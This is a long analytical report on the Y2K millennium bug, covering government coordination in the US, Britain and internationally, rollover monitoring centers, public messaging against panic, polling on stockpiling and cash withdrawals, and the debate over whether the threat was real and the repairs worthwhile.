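
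Published progress reports put similar pressure on industries. The Council issued its first assessment of the major sectors in January 1999 and updated it about every three months. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999) announced the April edition with a headline warning that "substantial work remains". The Senate committee believed this monitoring made organizations anxious not to finish last. Industries also began to assess each other, with banks examining telephone companies and telephone companies examining power suppliers.

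It is hard to tell how much the Council achieved by persuasion. Companies had their own reasons to make repairs, including avoiding lost sales and possible lawsuits. Much of the praise for the Council came from people who had taken part. GAO, for example, based its conclusions partly on a meeting of 22 participants, including Koskinen and Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee. The Council's clearest contribution was helping organizations learn from each other's work, which saved time whatever their reasons for making repairs.

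Britain relied more on outside checks. Action 2000, a company the government set up in 1997, advised small businesses and ran a National Infrastructure Programme for essential services. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* lists the programme's "Responsible Bodies", many of them regulators. These bodies arranged independent assessments of the organizations in their sectors, and Action 2000 published the results as red, amber or blue ratings. Blue meant that the assessors had found no risk of material disruption.

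Assessing utilities was easier in Britain, where national regulators oversaw a fairly small number of large ones. The United States had about 3,000 local electricity distributors alone, and American officials would have struggled to assess them all in the time available.

### Hearings and emergency money

Congress could put more pressure on federal agencies than Koskinen could on companies. Its committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years, 35 of them in the Senate committee. That committee could not pass laws, but it wrote hundreds of letters asking organizations about their readiness. It credited the letters with moving responsibility for Y2K in private companies from technical staff to top managers.

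The Federal Aviation Administration shows how outside scrutiny could help. In January 1998 GAO found that the agency had no central management for its Y2K work, no complete list of critical systems and no schedule for repairs. The agency then set up a strong program office on GAO's advice, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. Across the 24 largest agencies, the share of critical systems reported as ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The agencies reported these figures themselves, but federal systems had few serious faults at the rollover, which gives the figures some support.

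In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, $1.1 billion for defense and $2.25 billion for other agencies. This was about 40% of the government's final Y2K cost as counted by OMB, the White House budget office. Agencies had little freedom to move money between programs, as Nunno points out, so the fund mattered most for problems they found late. OMB reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury Department said it could not have prepared some critical systems without this money and the ability to reallocate its own resources.

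Money did not solve the problem of services that depended on several organizations. A food stamp payment, for example, relied on both federal and state computers. In March 1999 the Office of Management and Budget therefore named a lead agency for each of 42 important programs, and it later added a 43rd program. States ran ten of these programs. The Department of Agriculture hired a contractor to visit some states and help with testing and contingency plans.

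Close scrutiny also created unnecessary work. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the Air Force's Y2K effort, quotes a manager who spent two or three days at a time answering Pentagon questions about systems in the lowest priority category. The people who ran these systems could not see why anyone cared, since they would use pencil and paper if the systems broke. Other managers complained that they had to examine trivial systems as thoroughly as vital ones because senior officials would accept no risk.

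### From New York to regional groups

The United Nations passed a resolution in June 1998 calling on all countries to prepare, but Koskinen concluded that summer that the UN would not take on the problem by itself. He and Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, invited member countries to a meeting in New York that December. Koskinen had hoped for about 30 countries, but about 120 sent delegates. He later told Congress that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there".

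Like the invitation to the governors, this one made each country choose someone to send. The World Bank offered to pay travel costs for countries that could not afford them. Koskinen also helped form an international committee of 12 Y2K leaders so that the effort would not look purely American, and its members organized meetings on their own continents. More than 170 countries came to the second UN meeting in June 1999, and the Senate committee reported that nearly all of them had a serious national program by then.

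Delegates at the first meeting had wanted a body to connect their work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in February 1999 under Bruce McConnell, with UN sponsorship and World Bank funding. According to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, the center had a budget of $1 million. That is less than $6,000 for each of the 170 countries, so it could not pay for repairs.

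The International Y2K Cooperation Center mostly passed on information. It reports that it sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, and that its work included 45 conferences in eight regions. Regional meetings made sense because neighboring countries often shared power lines, pipelines and air routes, and knew more about each other than distant forecasters did. For example, when some observers worried about Russian gas supplies, the Finnish gas company publicly and correctly dismissed the concern. It bought all its gas from Russia, so it had good reason to check.

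The center was never an official part of the UN or the World Bank. It could approach governments in the name of both organizations without waiting for the organizations' usual approvals, but it had no authority over anyone. Toward the end of 1999, people working on Y2K would ask for help once and, if they met little interest, try somewhere else. They still needed formal channels to approve spending, and some institutions acted too slowly to be useful.

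Richer countries gave poorer ones more than $100 million in direct assistance, and the World Bank lent another $169 million for Y2K work. Together this was about 0.1% of the center's estimate of private spending worldwide.

The center also concluded that national coordinators had predicted the outcome better than outside experts. It argued that coordinators had good reason to be cautious, since the public would hold them responsible for a wrong prediction. This is plausible, but few countries had serious failures, so almost any optimistic prediction would have been right. The outcome therefore does not show that coordinators' reports would have revealed a country in real trouble.

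### Building a place to watch from

By early 1999 Koskinen had a network for tracking repairs but no way to follow events at the rollover. He told Dorobek (1999), in *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action*, that none of the government's roughly 15 emergency operations centers could collect reports from all of the federal agencies, states, private industry and other countries. In April he chose Peter Kind, a retired Army general who had run large communications systems, to head a new Information Coordination Center. *Executive Order 13127* (Clinton, 1999) formally created the center on 14 June, six and a half months before the rollover.

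Kind had to find money and staff, set up computers and agree with dozens of organizations on what they would report. In August the center had about 20 staff. Kind planned to test the reporting system in October and November, and in December only if necessary. The Senate committee later mentioned problems in a December exercise, when there would have been little time left to fix anything serious, but it did not describe them.

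The center eventually cost $50 million. The Council estimated that 175 to 200 people staffed it during the rollover, including agency officials, administrators and contractors who supported the data systems. It began working around the clock on 30 December. In *DoD Helps Governmentwide Preparations for Y2K Main Event*, Stone (1999) explains that its staff would monitor problems and inform decision makers but would not repair anything. Agencies had to solve their own problems at the lowest possible level.

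The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, assigned about 800 of its employees to the rollover. They worked at its headquarters, in its ten regions, with the states and at the coordination center. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at once and in direct contact with FEMA before an expected event. If a serious emergency developed, FEMA was to lead the response, as it did after hurricanes.

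### Reporting only the exceptions

The center's database showed a status for each sector, such as transportation, finance or health care. Staff presumed a sector was working normally, or green, unless someone reported an incident. A significant problem would turn it yellow, for caution, and significant disruption would turn it red.

This kept the number of messages manageable. If 3,000 electricity distributors had each sent an hourly all-clear, the center would have received 72,000 messages a day from them alone, and staff could easily have missed the few that mattered. But a town that lost both its power and its telephones might also send no report, and the center could mistake it for a town where everything worked.

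The center reduced this risk by using several sources. Eleven private organizations acted as national information centers for their industries, and staff also followed the news. Groups could report online, by telephone or by fax, and they could use FEMA's emergency network if all of these failed.

A fault in an airport warning system shows how the process worked. The system alerts air traffic controllers to sudden changes of wind near runways. GAO records the fault and the repair, and the steps in between follow the center's published procedures:

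1. At 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, when Greenwich Mean Time (GMT) reached 2000, the system displayed an error and stopped working at eight sites.
2. The Federal Aviation Administration dealt with the fault itself. All eight sites were back to normal in about two hours.
3. Meanwhile, aviation officials reported the incident to the coordination center. After someone approved the entry, the database automatically sent it to every agency that had asked for such information.
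4. Staff decided whether the incident changed the color for transportation. The aviation agency said the fault had not affected safety, service or capacity, so the sector would presumably have stayed green.
5. Koskinen could include the incident in his next press briefing.

The same fault could have had a different color during a storm, when controllers would have needed the warnings. The colors therefore showed the state of a service, not the number of date errors.

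### Warnings from earlier time zones

Midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before it reached Washington. If a power plant controller had failed there, American utilities using the same type would have had most of a day to prepare. The Defense Department's representative at the center, Randy Lovdahl, also planned to warn the military if he saw power cuts spreading near its overseas bases.

Time zones did not protect systems that ran on GMT, because these reached 2000 at the same moment everywhere. The airport warning system was one example. Another was the ground station of a military intelligence satellite system, which failed shortly after midnight GMT and was not fully operational again until 3 January.

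The Cooperation Center ran a similar watch for the rest of the world, and 159 countries took part. Each national coordinator reported a status before and after the date change. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000) records a call on 4 January between coordinators from several continents, the UN and the World Bank. By then 142 countries had sent reports. One report concerned an aluminium facility in Venezuela, where staff switched to manual operation after a temperature gauge failed.

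McConnell had worried that any trouble was "likely to happen in a lot of places at once". This would have made ordinary disaster aid difficult, because countries that usually helped might need help themselves. Government Executive reported that if regional authorities could not cope, the World Bank and the UN Development Program were ready to help diagnose faults, and a UN humanitarian office would coordinate donations of food and clothing. Nobody had to use this plan on a large scale. By 3 January, McConnell could say there were still no reports of serious disruption anywhere, according to International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000).

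### Thirty-two countries with nothing to report

Official reports of incidents were incomplete. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website. The Senate committee noted that reliable news services had reported many incidents in these countries. It explained that neither governments nor companies had any incentive to publicize their problems.

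Some of these gaps probably arose because people differed on what was worth reporting. In Sydney, for example, train ticket machines showed the wrong date, which a national coordinator could reasonably leave out of a report on whether transportation was working. Telephone outages in southern Australia are harder to explain this way, though they may have had another cause.

The reports were good enough to show whether a country needed help, which was their main purpose, but they are a poor record of how many systems failed. They left out many faults even in countries with free and active news media, so they are weak evidence that countries with little preparation had no more trouble than others.

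The small number of serious incidents also makes the American center difficult to judge. The Senate committee, whose staff had a desk there, concluded that the center had done its job. The center did collect reports from organizations that did not normally share them in real time, but its staff and computers never had to handle hundreds of urgent reports in one night.

### What closed in 2000

Most of these bodies closed within months. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. After the coordination center had monitored the leap day, OMB announced that the center would close too. Workers dismantled it in May. FEMA received about $4 million worth of equipment, including 300 computers, for use in its offices and at disaster sites.

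Many security officials wanted to keep the Y2K center as a base for responding to attacks on computer networks. A wave of such attacks had disrupted major websites in February 2000. *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) reports that AT&T, Cisco and KPMG offered to pay the center's running costs for a year if the government would pay to host it. An industry official complained that the companies got no answer until it was too late.

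Sally Katzen of OMB replied that the government had always planned to close the center. She said its success had come from partnerships and did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks". She also thought cybersecurity was a much harder problem than an event with a set date. Koskinen and the critics agreed that the relationships had mattered most, but the critics feared these would fade without a place to meet. Kind called the closure a missed "golden opportunity" in *Y2K center director laments what might have been* (Dorobek, 2000).

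Katzen was right that a center set up for one night was poorly suited to attacks that could come at any time. Keeping the facility would not have retained its staff, most of whom were on loan. But her argument about partnerships was a reason to continue them elsewhere, and the government had only partly done so. By mid-June 2000, the financial and telecommunications industries each had a new center for sharing information about computer threats, and officials expected several more by the end of the year.

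### What agencies kept

According to GAO's September 2000 review, tools and records lasted better than central leadership. The Environmental Protection Agency now had a full inventory of its computer systems, and the housing department had already reused its records of how systems were connected. The Customs Service planned to keep a tool its Y2K team had used to find data errors. GAO did not check the agencies' accounts, and nine months after the rollover, it was too early to know whether the agencies would keep their inventories up to date.

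GAO found that nobody had taken over Koskinen's government-wide role. It suggested that Congress create a federal chief information officer, who could give technology the full-time attention that Koskinen had given Y2K. OMB objected that its deputy director already had the necessary authority. It also argued that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security, because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline.

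The Air Force study found even less continuity. Many managers thought their Y2K experience would help protect computer networks, but the Air Force made little formal effort to use it. Air Force leaders had learned from Y2K to treat computer failure as a problem for the whole organization. But the Air Force then gave the protection of critical infrastructure back to its communications and computer staff, who were "fighting the same battles" again, according to one official.

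Part of the reason was that existing security programs concentrated on hostile attacks. Organizations had created the risk from two-digit years themselves as their systems grew more complex and connected, and no existing program was clearly responsible for such risks.

Managers needed the Air Force's new inventory to know which systems they had, but security staff saw a reason to classify it because an attacker could use it to choose targets. The inventory also needed constant updating, and one official warned that its information could become outdated very quickly without money to maintain it.

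## Official messages to prevent panic

Officials wanted managers to worry enough about Y2K to pay for repairs, but they did not want the public, who read the same newspapers, to hoard goods or rush to withdraw cash. Senator Robert Bennett described the task as "striking the balance between being Paul Revere and Chicken Little", that is, between a true warning and a false alarm. In Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999), the Agriculture Department's Catherine Woteki said that panic buying in the last weeks of 1999 was probably a bigger problem than the small disruptions Y2K might cause.

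### How a sound bank could run out of cash

Suppose a bank has 20,000 customers with $5,000 each, or $100 million in deposits. It keeps $4 million in cash and has lent out the rest. The loans are good, but the bank cannot quickly turn a thirty-year mortgage into cash, so it can pay only 800 customers, or 4% of the total, if they want to close their accounts. A customer can leave her money alone if she expects few others to withdraw, but she should go today if she expects 800 people to get there first. If enough customers think this way, the bank runs out of cash.

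Moderate caution could have the same effect. If 62% of the customers each took out an extra $500, that would add up to $6.2 million. Koskinen made a similar point about the whole economy. He thought it would have a big problem if 100 million Americans all did one thing differently in the same week.

Deposit insurance normally removes the reason for a run, because customers know they will get their money back eventually. It helped less before Y2K, because people who feared that cash machines and credit cards would stop working wanted banknotes in hand before the new year. Meeting that demand required a larger supply of notes.

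In March 1999 Gallup surveyed 2,653 American adults for the bank regulators. OCC's *Gallup survey on Y2K* (1999), released by the regulator of national banks, reports that 47% thought people would definitely or probably "panic and pull all of their money out of the bank". Fewer than 20% of account holders thought they were likely to do so themselves. About 69% of the people Gallup tried to interview did not take part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide. Many people seem to have worried more about how other depositors would react than about the date change itself.

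People applied the same reasoning to food. *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reports that of 515 people polled in the Chicago area in December, 34% planned to store food and 40% planned to store bottled water. Many expected no computer problems but wanted supplies in case their neighbors emptied the supermarkets.

### From warnings to reassurance

In 1998 some of the strongest official warnings came from Congress. Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038* replays ABC News coverage of 12 June, when a Senate panel reported that power failures could affect up to 40% of the country. Senator Christopher Dodd added that people would not want to be in an airplane, a lift or a hospital.

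Through 1998, the government's general information line received only 20 to 30 calls a month about Y2K. A dedicated line opened in January 1999 and had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April, according to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Operators told callers to expect glitches but said a long, widespread breakdown was unlikely. The project director for the line's contractor estimated that a tenth of callers were very anxious or panicking and half were badly informed. Some callers accused the operators of making excuses for the government.

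The government's standard advice was to prepare as if for a winter storm, with several days' food, water and medicine, some extra cash, blankets, flashlights and a car with the tank more than half full. The comparison gave people something familiar to do and implied that the trouble would end within days. Even so, Woteki complained that people took advice to store a few days' food as advice to hoard.

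Other forecasts were much darker, with websites predicting months without food, power or water, often alongside advertisements for survival supplies or gold bullion. While FEMA held a Y2K workshop in Denver, more than 100 vendors at a nearby exposition offered generators, water filters and freeze-dried food. A FEMA director in Kansas City blamed local militias, anti-government groups and some churches for telling people that the government was lying. Utne Reader's *Individual Preparation for Y2K* suggested storing two weeks to a month of extra canned goods.

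Computer experts could be just as cautious. In 1996 Anderson bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because he thought Y2K might cause civil unrest. His later survey of Cambridge University found little to fear.

The Council answered the rumors on its website, assuring readers that missiles would not launch themselves and pacemakers would not stop. It also helped towns hold "community conversations", at which local utilities, banks and emergency managers described their progress and took questions. Koskinen had noticed that people mostly wanted to know what would happen where they lived. He promised to attend any meeting a city could arrange within a couple of weeks. He expected four or five and went to 23.

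Koskinen acknowledged that "a lot of thoughtful people" favored telling the public to prepare for two or three weeks of outages, but he saw no evidence that the whole country needed to. The Senate committee's spokesman complained in mid-1999 that departments had said too little and asked why the president was not on television.

By autumn 1999, official messages were mostly reassuring. Koskinen (1999) told a House hearing on 4 November that the country's basic infrastructure was ready, including 99% of the electricity supply and 99.6% of banks. But he also said that "not every system will be fixed before January 1" and that some systems had already failed after repair and testing. He called public overreaction "in some ways our greatest challenge", advised people to store at least three days' food and water, and asked them to do it early.

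If 42% of households each bought three extra days' food in the same week, shops would need about 18% more food that week (0.42 × 3 ÷ 7). Spreading those purchases over the eight weeks left after the hearing would reduce the increase to about 2% a week.

### Britain's disowned shopping list

British officials gave conflicting advice about stockpiling food. In December 1998 a newspaper quoted Gwynneth Flower, who ran the government company Action 2000, as suggesting that people stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits. *Move made to halt hoarding for 2000* (Arthur, 1998) reports that the Cabinet Office responded the same day that there was "no reason to expect" disruption to supermarkets or essential services. Action 2000 then called the newspaper report misleading and said nobody needed to stockpile. A Cabinet Office spokesman suggested that the real issue was a holiday of 10 or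 11 days, when shops might close.

Robin Guenier, who had headed Taskforce 2000, an earlier Y2K body, thought "a little bit of panic might be a good idea". But he also thought that saying one thing one day and another the next would destroy confidence. The Independent called Flower's advice silly, but accepted that the government faced a dilemma because it wanted people to be "worried, but not too worried".

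Action 2000 still wanted people to worry more. In April 1999 its head of publicity, Elizabeth Allen, answered complaints about scaremongering by saying "we have not frightened them enough". The Register's *Shock tactics used to publicise Y2K threat* (1999) reports her remark alongside a proposal from the psychologist Mark Griffiths for advertisements showing ordinary people dying because of computer failures, such as a woman with cervical cancer who never received her screening reminder. Griffiths reasoned that the public would blame large organizations and force them to make repairs.

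The main public campaign was calmer. According to the UK Government's review, officials released information steadily through 1999 because a single burst at the end of the year might cause alarm. They also used business figures as spokespeople, since a supermarket's representative was more convincing than a minister about food supplies. By contrast, the UN's civil aviation body waited until December 1999 to open its website on the readiness of airports and airlines, and stories about planes falling from the sky continued in the meantime.

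### What people planned and what they did

Gallup (1999) asked Americans the same questions five times in just over a year. One was whether Y2K computer mistakes would cause "major problems, minor problems, or no problems at all". Respondents also said whether each precaution on a list was something they "probably will or will not do".

| Answer | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
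|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Thought banking systems were likely to fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 38% | 34% |
| Would stockpile food and water | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| Would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Would withdraw all their money | 16% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

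The last three polls each covered just over 1,000 adults. In 1999 only about half of each sample heard the list of precautions, so the figures on precautions have a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

Worry fell while planned stockpiling rose. Most of the rise came between December 1998 and March 1999, and the later changes are within the margin of error. People may have been following the winter-storm advice to store food without expecting a disaster, or protecting themselves against what their neighbors might do.

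The wording made a large difference. When Gallup asked the other half of the December 1999 sample an open-ended question about what precautions they planned, only 20% mentioned food and 51% planned nothing. In November 1999 Gallup had predicted that answers to the open-ended question would be the better guide to behavior, and it seems to have been right. CBS News' *Poll* (2000) of 707 adults on 2 January found that about a quarter said they had stocked up on food or water and 61% said they had done nothing. Some people may have played down their precautions once the date had passed. Only 16% said they had been worried, whereas two weeks earlier 29% had told Gallup they were at least somewhat concerned.

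In the bank regulators' polls, 62% of account holders said in March that they would definitely or probably withdraw extra money. Gallup's *Attitudes and Prospective Behavior of Banking Consumers Concerning Y2K* (1999) puts the share at 44% between mid-November and mid-December, although the question was now about keeping extra cash "on hand". About half of this group planned to take less than $500, and a fifth planned to take $1,000 or more. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the average is roughly $700 per person. With some 80 million people in the group, that comes to well over $50 billion.

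The public probably withdrew much less. Lambert and Stanton, in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency*, report that notes in circulation rose by 22.1% in the year to December 1999, to $601.2 billion. This was about $70 billion more than the usual 8% annual growth would have produced. But the figure includes notes in banks' own vaults, and Deseret News' *No big dash for cash so funds head to Fed* (2000) reported that most of the Y2K money never left those vaults. If so, the public withdrew less than $35 billion more than usual, and no run occurred. The Federal Reserve (1999) had said in August that it did not expect extraordinary demand, although it had stocked up on notes anyway.

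### Whether candor kept people calm

Koskinen credited frank reporting for the calm. In his 2020 account for Government Executive, he recalled that the Council had asked industries to publish quarterly progress reports. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40% finished would cause panic. Koskinen replied that a liar would claim to be done, so people would believe the 40% figure and would later believe the industry when it reported that it had finished. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gave similar advice in his two-page 1999 guide, *Y2K*. He thought that people rarely panic when they have had fair warning, and that too much reassurance makes them angry about even a small failure.

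The polls fit this account. The share of bank customers who had heard from their bank about Y2K rose from 24% in March to 70% in late autumn, as concern fell. In August 1999 Gallup concluded that the public assurances seemed to be working. But the repairs were also advancing, so the news was improving however frankly officials reported it. The bank letters also came too late to explain the largest fall in the table. The share of people expecting major problems had already dropped from 34% to 21% by early March.

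Early in 1999, the Council reported that most other countries were significantly behind the United States in their Y2K preparations. On 28 December, 70% of 622 American adults told Gallup that major problems were likely abroad. These problems did not occur. People may have been relying on official reports, including the part that was wrong, but they may also have trusted their own country more.

### Whether fear made executives pay

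Some technology workers remember public alarm as helpful to the repair effort. *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change* (Harihareswara, 2019) quotes a programmer who called public panic "literally the only reason" that rich executives paid attention. A technology worker interviewed by The Spectator recalled that IT staff pushed for repairs at first, and that executives took notice once the media storm was large enough.

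The timing of Y2K repairs is evidence against public fear as their main cause. Most American bank regulators began active work on Y2K in June 1996, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and the New York Stock Exchange finished its repairs that year. Crawford (2001) describes managers at international banks organizing a joint Y2K project between November 1997 and April 1998. The public was still calm in June 1998, when Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer Chaos* found that only one in five Americans expected major problems in their own lives. Many large organizations had been making repairs for years by the time the government's telephone line was receiving large numbers of calls.

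Press coverage could still have moved executives directly, without frightening the public first. Drawing on several studies, Harihareswara suggests that executives responded to a mixture of media attention, regulators, auditors, insurers and industry groups. Harihareswara also suggests that they had to believe that neither doomsayers nor IT departments seeking more power were exaggerating the threat, so wild predictions may have delayed some repairs. Umpleby observed that managers who learned what Y2K could do often went through a period of denial before acting.

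Anderson's experience suggests that managers could respond to a measured warning. At a seminar in July 1998, he told representatives of Cambridge's departments and colleges that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The seminar persuaded departmental Y2K officers to take the problem seriously, and they spent the next few months listing and checking their systems.

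Public fear may have mattered more for organizations that started Y2K repairs in 1999, many of them small. Company records could show whether boards approved Y2K budgets after a burst of alarming coverage, a regulator's letter or an auditor's question. Companies that sold only to other businesses would be a useful comparison because the public had little influence over them. If they spent as much and as early as supermarkets with similar software, public fear was probably not the main reason for the spending.

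Testing Koskinen's claim that candor calmed people would require records of daily withdrawals from bank branches in towns that held community conversations at different times. If he was right, withdrawals should have fallen after each town's meeting, compared with towns that had not yet held theirs. National polls cannot isolate this effect because the whole country was hearing better news at the same time.

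## Whether the threat was real and the repairs worked

People did not need most of the food and cash they had stored for the rollover, and many concluded that the repairs had been unnecessary too. Quiggin cites a survey conducted in 2000, in which 63% of 1,750 technology professionals and consumers thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

The argument over Y2K has lasted partly because it combines three questions: whether the date fault was real, whether failures would have spread from system to system, and whether the last dollar spent on repairs was worthwhile. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

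### Faults that got through

The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists 13 pages of faults, but the committee could not check each one. Other lists also need careful reading. For example, Thomas repeats a report of 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, including the United States, although the known faults at American nuclear plants were all in support systems. Four cases are documented in enough detail to show what went wrong.

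The first concerns Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. A Y2K problem at a bank that handled the program's electronic transfers delayed $50 million in payments by one day. Medicare's contractors also had to return claims that doctors and hospitals had submitted with dates in 1900 or 2099. One contractor received about 11,000 of them. So unrepaired billing software was still in use and misreading the year, but the contractors' checks caught the bad dates.

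The double billing of credit cards is a clearer example of an unrepaired system. It affected shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software. According to Thomas, some customers were charged for the same purchase once a day until someone installed the upgrade.

The spy satellite failure, by contrast, came from a repair. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that a ground station lost contact with a satellite for two to three hours. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) explains that engineers had tested the Y2K fix in sections, because an end-to-end test would have meant stopping the system, and one section proved incompatible with another. That night, staff set up a manual procedure that ran at about 50% of normal capacity, and they raised it to about 90% over two days. Thomas describes only a trickle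 of data for several days, and the Pentagon kept too much secret for outsiders to tell which account is right. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* adds that this was the only significant breakdown among several thousand repaired Pentagon systems. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called it "a significant event" with "insignificant consequences", according to CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky*.

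The fourth case did the most harm. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, the PathLAN program used a pregnant woman's blood test results, age, weight and stage of pregnancy to estimate the risk that her baby had Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000 it calculated ages incorrectly. The hospital told one woman in February that her risk was 1 in 1,320, but the corrected figure was 1 in 80, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks*.

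The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* describes the official inquiry into the error. About 150 women received wrong results before the error was discovered on 24 May. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff had noticed odd results but assumed they were seeing a different mix of women. The inquiry blamed overconfidence after years of good service.

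Thomas recalls that a health visitor found the error after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, while The Independent credits a routine audit. The audit is more likely because the hospital normally tested women by the 18th week. A woman tested on 4 January would have been at most about 38 weeks pregnant on 24 May, so few of the babies would have been born by then.

Other repairs and replacements went wrong. About 20,000 customers in Manatee County, Florida, received their utility bills a month late after a change meant to fix Y2K. Thomas, who later served as an expert witness in the case, describes an Australian utility whose hastily installed replacement system could not issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The company ran out of money and the state government had to rescue it. Anyone who counts every fault of early 2000 as evidence of what unrepaired systems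 would have done will therefore overestimate the danger.

Tests before the rollover are better evidence of that danger, because they examined systems before they were repaired. Thomas lists a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and others that would have made ships lose their steering. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Engineers at the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and three of those (4%) had a date problem. Kraft treated all the controllers as critical, because it would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor.

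Some of these reports are secondhand. Thomas heard about a serious error on BP's oil platforms from his own consultants, who had found it and had reason to stress its importance. The Swedish reactor failed safely, by shutting down. But together with the Sheffield case, the test results leave little doubt that the date fault was real and that it was present in some important equipment.

### Why a quiet night proves so little

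A disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen. Because of this problem, often called the prevention paradox, the rollover to 2000 could not settle whether the Y2K threat was real and the repairs worked.

The quiet rollover is weak evidence that the Y2K threat was trivial. A quiet rollover was perhaps 90% likely if the threat was serious and the repairs were good, and 99% likely if the threat was trivial. Someone who had thought a serious threat and a trivial one equally likely would therefore raise the chance that it was trivial from 50% to only 52%.

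Suppose the same person looks only at systems that nobody repaired. If the threat was serious, those systems had perhaps a 20% chance of escaping major trouble. If they did escape, the chance that the threat was trivial rises to 83%. The percentages are invented, but they show why organizations and countries that did little repair work matter so much in the dispute.

The Conversation complains that opponents of climate policy and vaccination cite Y2K as proof that experts cannot be trusted. These opponents rely on the fact that little went wrong on the night the date changed, which is weak evidence. The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the threat in print during 1999, relied on stronger evidence.

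### The case for waiting

Quiggin starts with places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. Yet these countries had no serious disruption, and neither did schools and small businesses that had made no repairs.

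Quiggin's second argument starts from Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, about 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of 2000. On that forecast, almost two failures would follow for every one in 1999. Many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999, some of them badly prepared, and no critical system was reported to have failed. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even with no further repairs.

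That inference is reasonable for accounting software but too strong overall. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six more would have been expected in 2000. Controllers that used only the current date had also not yet gone through the date change. Because the evidence arrived during 1999, acting on it could have saved only the money that organizations had not yet spent.

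Even sensible managers might have overspent to avoid blame. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and prevents a 2% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000, so the company should wait. But a manager who waits and is unlucky may lose her job, perhaps after a lawsuit over a risk the company knew about. If she pays for the repair and nothing happens, she can say it worked. Quiggin thought this asymmetry mattered more than lobbying by consultants, who had amplified an existing worry and profited from it.

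He also used fear of lawsuits to explain why English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, made the greatest effort. That part fits the facts less well. The Senate committee cites analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Anderson heard from Dutch doctors that their hospitals were testing equipment earlier and more thoroughly than British ones. Fear of lawsuits may have raised spending, but it cannot explain the Dutch and Danish programs.

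Quiggin concluded that most organizations should have used fix on failure, except for "mission-critical" systems that had to respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. He argued that people already coped with billing errors and computer outages elsewhere, and could cope with a few more.

### What a university found when it looked

Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge University tested this view before the outcome was known. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran hospital clinics, laboratories, what were effectively hotels, and a unit that flew aircraft. Anderson considered them a broad sample of small and medium-sized organizations.

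In July 1998 Anderson estimated a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption (such as the loss of utilities in some areas), a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage.

The departments then marked their critical systems and either tested them or asked the supplier. The results came back in early 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the others into five categories.

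| Category | Example | What happened or would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Needs its date reset after the rollover | Many PCs, some pH meters | Staff reset it by hand |
| Failure does not matter to users | Heart recorder that puts the wrong date on its tape | Doctors file a report on the tape, not the tape itself |
| Best left to the research team | Instruments the team built itself | Only the team suffers if the repair is late |
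| Would have failed without a patch | Magnetic resonance scanners | Suppliers delivered patches in time |
| Could not be patched | Radiation counters, door and alarm systems | The university replaced them |

None of the systems in the last category would have caused a catastrophe if the university had not found the fault until January. A failed electronic door, for example, could be fitted with a metal lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who did nothing was behaving rationally.

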